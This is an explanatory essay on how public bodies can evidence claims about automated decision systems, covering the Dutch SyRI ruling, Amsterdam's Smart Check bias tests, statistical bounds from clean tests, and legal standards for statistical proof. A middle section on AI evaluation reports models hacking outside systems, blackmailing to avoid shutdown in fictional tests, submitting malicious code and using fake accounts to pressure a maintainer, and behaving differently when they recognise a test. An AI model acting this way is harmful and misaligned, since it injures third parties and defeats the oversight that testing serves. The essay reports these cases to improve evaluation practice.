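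The Dutch state was also secretive about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a separate system that analysed personal data to predict who was likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. After several organisations sued, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the government refused during the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI used personal data to draw inferences about fraud. The court was not persuaded that the state had to hide how the model worked, though some secrecy is arguably justified because people who know which indicators raise a score can try to avoid them.

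Secrecy also weakened the state's defence of its safeguards. A government may promise, for example, that experts remove discriminatory indicators before it uses a system, but judges cannot check this without seeing the indicators. The people under suspicion cannot check it either, and Human Rights Watch says it was nearly impossible for them to challenge a decision to investigate them.

The court accepted that detecting fraud was a pressing social need, as OpenGlobalRights explains, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion into people's privacy. It also warned that, without more information about how SyRI worked, the system might discriminate on socio-economic grounds, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*. The law failed because it lacked adequate safeguards, so nobody had to prove that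 SyRI had discriminated or that its predictions were wrong.

The judgment is final because the state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, a Dutch privacy organisation. It is a first-instance ruling on one Dutch law, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. But any public body that keeps a model secret takes a similar risk, because it may be withholding the only evidence that could support its assurances.

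### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city later gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

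The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that could act as substitutes for them. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type designed to let people see how it calculates its scores. Investigators looked into applicants who scored above 0.56, and could demand bank statements or visit their homes.

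The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model had no information about nationality, its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed considerably.

| Results of the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
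| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Chance that a flag was wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the measure in the last row, it did worse for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of those it flagged did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports explains that a model cannot satisfy all these measures at once if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. A public body's claim that its model is fair therefore means little unless it says which measure it used.

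To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

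The city also measured its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before they introduce a model. The direction of the bias changed from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Whom the process wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men, non-Dutch nationals and especially people with non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men, with little difference by nationality |
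| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Before the pilot, the city published its assurances in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The *Researchworthiness* entry states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics", and that it is better than a staff member at identifying applications worth investigating. The city also promised "meaningful human intervention", with one employee checking each flag, another investigating and a third making the final decision. Staff would receive training to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

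The city had evidence for the first two claims from its bias tests and from internal testing that had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. But the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

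In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The aim was to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

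Part of the difference may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent difference would mean about 18 more women were wrongly flagged, which could easily happen by chance. Even so, the pilot does not support the city's assurance, because a pilot too small to prove bias cannot show that the model is fair.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. He acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

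The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, told the Pulitzer Center that this decision also involved bias. His criticism is fair, because a public body that rejects a model for unequal results is still accountable for unequal results from its staff.

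Amsterdam could have defended the narrower claim that, on applications from a particular year, the reweighted model wrongly flagged about the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. That would have remained true after the pilot. The published claim was about how the model "treats different groups", which readers would naturally take to include future applicants. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but as of its last update in September 2025, the entry still said that the model treated groups more equally and outperformed staff.

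## What can tests of a model's behaviour establish?

A language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, generates text in response to an input called a prompt. Public bodies use these models to summarise files, draft letters and answer questions. Amsterdam's developers could see how each of 15 pieces of information changed an applicant's risk score, but nobody can yet trace a large language model's output back to its prompt as completely. An assurance about a language model therefore depends mostly on evidence of how it behaves.

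### Kinds of evidence

Behavioural evaluations are the most familiar kind of evidence. A benefits agency could have the model summarise 1,000 closed files whose contents experienced officers have agreed on, then count the summaries that omit or invent an important fact. This gives an error rate for files like those in the test. The accuracy of that rate depends on how well the markers spot bad summaries. If they notice only half of them, the true error rate is twice the measured one.

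An audit searches for misbehaviour instead of sampling ordinary cases. Auditors, often with another model's help, invent situations in which the model being tested might go wrong and see what it does. One example proves that a kind of misbehaviour is possible. But auditors pick situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, so its frequency in the audit is a poor guide to its frequency in ordinary use.

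An audit that finds no problems proves less than one that does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for signs that models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models. Later in April 2026, AISI reported some improvements in newer models but called them "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. It had tried a limited number of scenarios, and the models might have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

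Researchers also use interpretability tools to study a model's internals, meaning the calculations between the prompt and the output, which can reveal things that the output does not. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has trained Claude to translate some of these calculations into readable text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of test transcripts without writing this down.

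A public body could use findings about a model's internals to support other evidence, but would be unwise to promise on this basis alone that the model never takes nationality into account. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now works on narrower questions that it can check by experiment. Whether a model's own explanation of its output is true is a separate problem.

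A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* defines it as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. An agency might claim that its summarising tool will not cause wrongful refusals, because serious omissions are rare in files like its own, officers open the original documents before refusing anyone, and the agency repeats its tests whenever the tool changes. Each reason needs its own proof. The safety case adds no new evidence, but it sets out the reasons so that a court or an auditor can challenge each one.

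Some of the strongest reasons in a safety case do not depend on the model's behaviour. If a model has no connection to the payment system, the agency can promise that the model cannot stop a payment, however badly it behaves. Someone must still check that there is no connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

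These incidents also illustrate monitoring, which examines what a system has done in use. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious.

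An agency can monitor its system by having experienced officers redo a random sample of live decisions from the original documents. This may be the best evidence available, because the cases are real. But the agency learns of errors only after people have suffered them. It can avoid that harm by running the system alongside the existing process without acting on its output, as Amsterdam did at first.

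### What a clean test proves

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero. It could also be low enough for 3,000 tests to have missed it. Statisticians can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

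(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were that high or higher, 3,000 clean tests in a row would happen at most about one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

The table applies the formula to an agency that makes 500,000 decisions a year.

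| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 500,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the agency can defend the statement "our tests support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent", but it cannot defend "the system does not make this mistake", because the mistake could still affect up to about 500 people a year.

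To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the agency needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. A computer can run them quickly, but somebody has to know the right answer to each. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check one result, 300,000 checks will take 100,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. Automatic marking takes less labour, but the agency then also needs evidence that the marker is reliable.

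A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, which allows nearly 800 failures in 500,000 decisions. If the agency corrects the fault and reruns the same 3,000 cases until they all pass, it cannot go back to claiming 0.1 per cent, because its staff used those cases to correct the system. The agency needs fresh cases to learn how the system handles others.

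The 95 per cent confidence level is a statistical convention, not a legal standard of proof. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so the same 3,000 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.15 per cent. An agency should state which confidence level it used.

The bound for the whole caseload can also be far too optimistic for a small group within it. If 60 of the 3,000 test files come from self-employed claimants, the agency has only 60 clean tests for that group, and the model's failure rate on their files could be as high as 5 per cent. This matters for equal treatment because people with unusual files are often those the law specifically protects, such as disabled people or recent migrants.

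### Tests that differ from real cases

The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will face. Published benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, almost never are. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, is an extreme example. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that the compilers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025, partly because the questions were chosen this way. Neither that score nor a high score on another benchmark would be a guide to how often GPT-4o misreads a payslip.

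Even a test of the right subject can mislead if the model is later used in a different way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Anthropic's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, had worked well enough while people mainly chatted with the models but had not prepared them to act on their own with software tools, such as an email account. An agency changes a model's job in much the same way if it tests the model as a question-answering service and then lets it update case records.

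The company first tried to fix this by training a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the good conduct, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

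Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. An agency faces that problem whenever a supplier quotes a score on a published test. A test that the agency wrote and kept private is better evidence, unless the supplier can show that it did not train the model on questions similar to the published ones.

Some alignment training did carry over to tests unlike the training examples. In the most successful experiment, the model was trained on conversations in which a user described an ethical problem and the model gave careful advice, so the model itself faced no dilemma. This improved the test results as much as the best training on near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. Still, Kutasov and colleagues write that a later model's score of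 0 per cent on these tests does not guarantee safety in all situations. They also trained models on documents about how Claude should behave, and found that the models then gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the intended character.

These findings mean that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. A department that has tested a model on student visas cannot assume the same results for asylum claims. It would need to test the model on asylum files, including long, badly scanned and poorly translated ones.

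### Wording, repetition and errors that come together

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because its text generation usually involves some chance. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Researchers at AISI found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how readily a model agrees with the user. An officer who types "Confirm that this job history is inconsistent" may therefore get a different answer from a colleague who asks whether it is consistent. A test that uses one fixed prompt will not detect differences caused by wording.

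*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent models are on questions that people find easy. Its benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave the prompts repeatedly to 18 models from several companies.

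The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. In every family of related prompts, they answered correctly at least some of the time. When a family counted as passed only if the model was consistently right across its prompts and on repeated tries, the same five models passed an average of 85.8 per cent of families. Across all 18 models, which included versions built for speed, the share of families a model got right at least once exceeded the share it got right consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

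Which of these figures an agency needs depends on the assurance it gives. If it says that 97 per cent of its summaries are correct, it needs the single-try figure, because each claimant's file usually goes through the system once. It needs the figure for consistency if it says that the system treats like cases alike, or if one decision depends on several outputs. A model that reads each document correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will read every document in a four-document file correctly only about 89 per cent of the time.

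Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their percentages do not transfer to government work. The pattern of errors is more useful. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Counting mugs is different from reading a form, but the result is a good reason to test photographs and scans separately from typed documents.

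Related test cases also weaken the statistics. Suppose that an agency takes 100 files and writes 30 versions of each, changing names, dates and wording, to make 3,000 tests. If the model passes them all, the agency has not learned as much as it would from 3,000 different files. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each file and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a file go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With *ρ* at 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 194, and the upper bound is about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.1. With *ρ* at 1, they are worth 100, and the bound is 3 per cent. That would allow 15,000 failures in 500,000 decisions.

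Errors cluster in real use as well. A model that misreads one payslip from a particular employer will probably misread the others, so its mistakes may fall almost entirely on that employer's staff. The average error rate could look excellent while the model nearly always assesses one group wrongly. Related errors are much easier to trace than unrelated ones, because once somebody identifies the pattern, the agency can search its records for everyone affected.

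### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Unlike a small or unrepresentative sample, this problem cannot be fixed by running more tests of the same kind. If a model recognises all 300,000 tests, the results give the agency very precise evidence of how it behaves when tested, but may not show how it behaves in use.

The best recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, during a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed the model access to the real internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI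 cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute learned what was happening when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

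AISI then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of eight models, when run through these exercises, tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
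|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did better, but they also recognised much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be being tested in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A buyer would naturally conclude from the improvement that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but the results do not establish this.

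The score of zero for GPT-5.5 needs a different caution. When this model did not complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, not that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. It might well have done worse in an exercise with fewer obstacles. Both models that scored zero could also still fail in up to about 3 per cent of similar scenarios, because a clean result in 100 different scenarios does not rule out a failure rate that low.

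A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid if real people could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. They were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real person as simulated in the original incident.

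They also compared the models' actions with their answers to questions. They took a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

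This result matters for a common assurance, that a department has instructed its system to disregard nationality and the system's answers confirm that it does. This shows only that the instruction exists and how the model answers a question about itself. To find out whether nationality affects the output, the department has to change the nationality in a set of files and compare the results. In this experiment, the researchers put the instructions in a summary of earlier work. A department would normally put them in the main prompt, where they may work better.

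Public bodies should be careful about how much they infer from these tests, which concerned long hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work, and a model that summarises a housing application has little opportunity to attack anyone. The lesson about method still applies. A model may work unusually carefully on an obviously invented applicant called "Test Person", with a tidy file and one planted error. Real closed files, with the names changed and the mess left in, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

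### Changes after the test

Test results apply to the version of a model that was tested, and suppliers release new versions often. In AISI's tests, attempted deliveries fell from 60 per cent with Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent with Mythos 5.1, but rose from 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. A newer or more capable version therefore does not necessarily behave better.

A supplier's statement that the new version had the same safety training as the old one is not enough to show that both have the same values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how an AI system should behave, then gave them alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

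An agency can also undermine its own tests by rewriting the prompt, connecting a new database, giving the model another tool or even changing its name. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the prompt gave the AI a different name, perhaps because the model then relied less on its training in how Claude should behave. Public bodies often give chatbots their own names. A new name won't necessarily make a chatbot misbehave, but it is a reason to run the tests with the name and prompt that the public will encounter.

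An agency also cannot simply add tests of old versions to tests of the current one. If it runs 1,000 tests without a failure on each of three successive versions, only the last 1,000 count for the version in use, and the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 0.3 per cent. The agency could argue that the versions are similar enough to combine the results, but it would have to prove that too.

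An agency can manage these problems if it keeps good records and its contract prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice. It can then repeat its tests before each change, using answers that officers have already agreed. A defensible assurance would give the version, the date, the prompt and the type of file. A statement such as "In March, version 4.1 made no serious omission in 3,000 randomly chosen student visa files" remains true after the supplier releases version 4.2, but a general claim that the system makes no serious omissions may not.

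Agencies can also get warnings from suppliers' disclosures of what goes wrong in use. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. An agency that uses one of the affected models can test for the same behaviour in its own work. But a supplier may be unable to see what happens inside an agency's system, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

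### The comparison with officials

It may seem unfair to require a model to pass 300,000 tests without a failure when nobody requires even 300 of the official it assists. Officials misread documents, get tired and disagree with one another, and public bodies seldom measure how often. Amsterdam was an exception, because it tested its caseworkers as well as its model. If it had tested only the model, it would have found the bias in the new process and missed the bias in the old one.

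Models are also easier to test than officials in some important ways. An agency can give a model the same file 1,000 times and see how often the answer changes, or change only the applicant's nationality and compare the results. An official who was given the same file repeatedly would remember it. The agency can also test a model before it affects anybody, and again after every correction. To collect 3,000 decisions from an official who decides 1,000 files a year, the agency would have to wait three years, during which the official would gain experience and the rules would probably change.

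People can also recognise a test, and Transformer notes that they are on their best behaviour when they think someone cares. An official who knows that a supervisor is checking a file will probably read it more carefully, so a department that audits its staff openly may also underestimate their errors.

These are good reasons to measure both, but they do not justify a lower standard of evidence for the model or help a department that has measured neither. A department can defend the assurance "more accurate than our staff" only if it has given the model and its staff the same kind of files and had someone mark the results without knowing which came from the model. If officers will use the model's summaries, the department should compare officers who have the summaries with officers who do not, since that is the choice it is making.

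Such a comparison has to be fairly large. Suppose officers make serious errors in 3 per cent of files on their own and in 2 per cent with the model's help. Across 50,000 files, the model would prevent about 500 serious errors. But in a test with 1,000 files on each side, the department would expect 30 errors without the model and 20 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need nearly 4,000 files on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of confidence.

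The pattern of errors may also differ. Fifty officers who each decide 1,000 files with a 2 per cent error rate make 1,000 mistakes in total, as does one model that decides all 50,000 files at the same rate. But officers have different weaknesses, so an applicant whom one officer misunderstands may do better when another reconsiders the file. If the same model prepares both the original decision and the reconsideration, it may misread the same document twice. A department relying on a favourable comparison should therefore look at who suffers the remaining errors, as well as how many there are.

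## Can an error rate justify a decision about one person?

An agency that has carefully measured its system's error rate still has to work out what the rate proves about a particular claimant. Suppose it receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are from people who are not entitled to the money. Its system flags 90 per cent of those 200 claims, but also 5 per cent of the valid ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
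|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Valid claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the statement "our system is about 95 per cent accurate" is true. But this does not mean that a flagged claim is 95 per cent likely to be wrongful. Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims, or 27 per cent, are wrongful. The other 490 are false positives, meaning people or cases that a system wrongly flags.

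Accuracy is a poor guide here because valid claims outnumber wrongful ones by 49 to 1. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate. The chance that a flagged claim is wrongful depends on the share of all claims that are wrongful (2 per cent), as well as on how often the system flags each kind:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If a supplier tests the same system on equal numbers of valid and wrongful claims, about 95 per cent of its flags will be correct. The agency cannot repeat that figure to the public, because its own caseload contains far fewer wrongful claims.

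Lawyers call a similar mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *A Numbers Game?* (Rose, 2021), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice on statistics in public law, gives the example of Sally Clark, whom an English jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons. An expert had testified that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Even if that figure was right, it was not the chance that her sons had died naturally, since double murders are also very rare. The Court of Appeal later said that the jury should never have heard the evidence. An agency makes the same mistake if it sees that the system flags only 5 per cent of valid claims and concludes that only 5 per cent of flagged claims are valid, when the real figure is 73 per cent.

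The flags are still useful for deciding which claims to check. Officers find 180 wrongful claims by checking the 670 flagged ones, whereas they would find about 13 by checking 670 claims at random.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

An overall accuracy figure can also hide who the errors harm. Suppose another system assesses two groups of 1,000 claimants, and each group makes 100 wrongful claims.

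| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims missed | 40 | 10 |
| Valid claims flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of a flag for a valid claim | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Chance that a flag is wrong | 14% | 31% |

The system makes 50 errors in each group. Most of the errors in Group A let people keep money they are not entitled to, while most of those in Group B put people with valid claims under suspicion. The system is therefore equally accurate for both groups, but a person with a valid claim is four times as likely to face an investigation in Group B as in Group A.

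Courts often compare proportions when they decide whether a rule disadvantages a group. In the 2017 *Essop* case, Home Office staff challenged a test they had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority and older candidates passed much less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference to show that the test disadvantaged them. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI systems, claimants from Group B could rely on the unequal false positives without explaining how the model produced them. The agency could still try to justify the difference.

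Raw totals may prove much less. In another English case, campaigners showed that women made up over 98 per cent of those convicted of soliciting for prostitution. The Court of Appeal replied that this meant only that more women committed the offence. The campaigners needed evidence that the law treated women who solicited worse than men who did. Similarly, if 80 per cent of an agency's false positives are women, the reason may simply be that most of its claimants are women.

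Group statistics can also shift the burden of proof to the government. In *D.H. v Czech Republic*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a survey of head teachers in the Ostrava region, which showed that Roma children were 27 times more likely than other children to be in special schools. The court accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but they confirmed a trend that other evidence also showed. It therefore presumed indirect discrimination and required the government to show that the difference had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

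However, English judges are not always willing to assess such evidence. In a challenge to police stop-and-search powers, they declined to settle a dispute about the statistics without proper expert reports. Rose suggests that public law could learn from trade mark cases, in which a party that relies on a survey must disclose how many surveys it ran, how it ran them and all the answers it received. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an agency from running five fairness tests and showing the court only the most favourable one.

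### The blue bus problem

The usual standard of proof in civil cases is that a fact must be more likely true than not. A flag that is right 27 per cent of the time falls well short of this. With the same caseload, a flagged claim would be more likely wrongful than valid only if the system flagged fewer than 180 of the 9,800 valid claims, or about 1.8 per cent. For 95 per cent of flags to be right, it could flag at most 9 valid claims. The agency would need more than 3,000 tests on valid claims without a false flag to support a false-flag rate that low, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of tests.

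Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether even a system that good could settle a case by itself. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a well-known version of the problem. A bus hits a pedestrian on a route with 100 buses, 80 owned by the Blue Bus company and 20 by the Red Bus company. The only witness could not tell whose bus it was. The probability that it was a Blue bus is 80 per cent, yet most people think a court should not hold Blue Bus liable on this evidence.

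The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 case in which a Massachusetts court rejected evidence of a bus company's market share. Fischer notes in *The Case for Sensitivity* that practitioners and scholars commonly trust an eyewitness more than market share, even when the two seem equal in every relevant way. An eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time is also wrong in one case in five.

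One explanation is that courts should treat people as unique individuals, an objection to statistical proof that Shaviro lists in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* quotes a similar view, that individual evidence is "about the individual in a way that statistical evidence is ...". This distinction is hard to apply to a risk score, which may combine dozens of facts about one claimant. Those facts are individual, but the conclusion depends on how other people with similar facts behaved.

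Shaviro also lists the objection that statistical proof makes it certain that some innocent people will suffer. An agency that demanded repayment from all 670 flagged claimants would know that it was wronging 490 of them. But an agency that measured its officers' error rate would also know roughly how many people they wronged, and nobody thinks it should stop deciding claims. The objection is more convincing when the agency could have avoided many of the errors with further checks.

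Another explanation is sensitivity, which means that the evidence would probably have been different if the fact had been different. If the bus had been red, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue would still have owned 80 of the 100 buses. Agencies can apply this test when, for example, a system flags a childcare claim because the family lives far from the nursery. The family would live there whether or not the claim was valid, so the distance is weak evidence against that particular claim. Attendance records showing that the child never came are stronger evidence, because they would probably have been different if the claim had been valid.

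Supporters of sensitivity add that people have less reason to obey the law if courts punish them for statistics they cannot change. In this example, claiming honestly does not protect a family from being flagged. The argument is weaker for the buses, because Blue's drivers would still have good reasons to drive carefully.

Ross, who writes on the philosophy of legal proof, rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics and thinks even the usual view of the Blue Bus case needs reconsidering. DNA evidence is a good reason to be cautious about any absolute rule against relying on statistics, because its strength depends largely on statistics about how rarely profiles match by chance. It can also be hard to insist that a court must ignore several independent statistics that point to the same person.

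But the injured pedestrian may have no way to find out which bus it was, whereas a benefits agency can usually get better evidence, as Centrelink could have. This difference is a stronger argument against deciding benefit claims by error rates than the idea that statistics can never prove anything about an individual.

### Where American law accepts statistics

The US Constitution guarantees due process, or fair procedure, before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the current procedure together with the probable value of more safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost.

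George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that his disability appeared to have ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more information. He disputed one of its statements about his condition, but the agency stopped his benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

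The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It reasoned that he could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won, and that the decision about his benefits depended mostly on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. In an earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because those recipients had almost nothing else to live on.

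Eldridge's supporters argued that the high rate of successful appeals showed that the procedure was inadequate. The two sides' figures ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending largely on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. The Court considered this information relevant but "certainly not controlling" (FindLaw, *Mathews v. Eldridge*). People could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time.

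In this case, the error rate was relevant to which procedure the government had to provide. It was not evidence about whether Eldridge was disabled, which the agency had decided from his medical reports.

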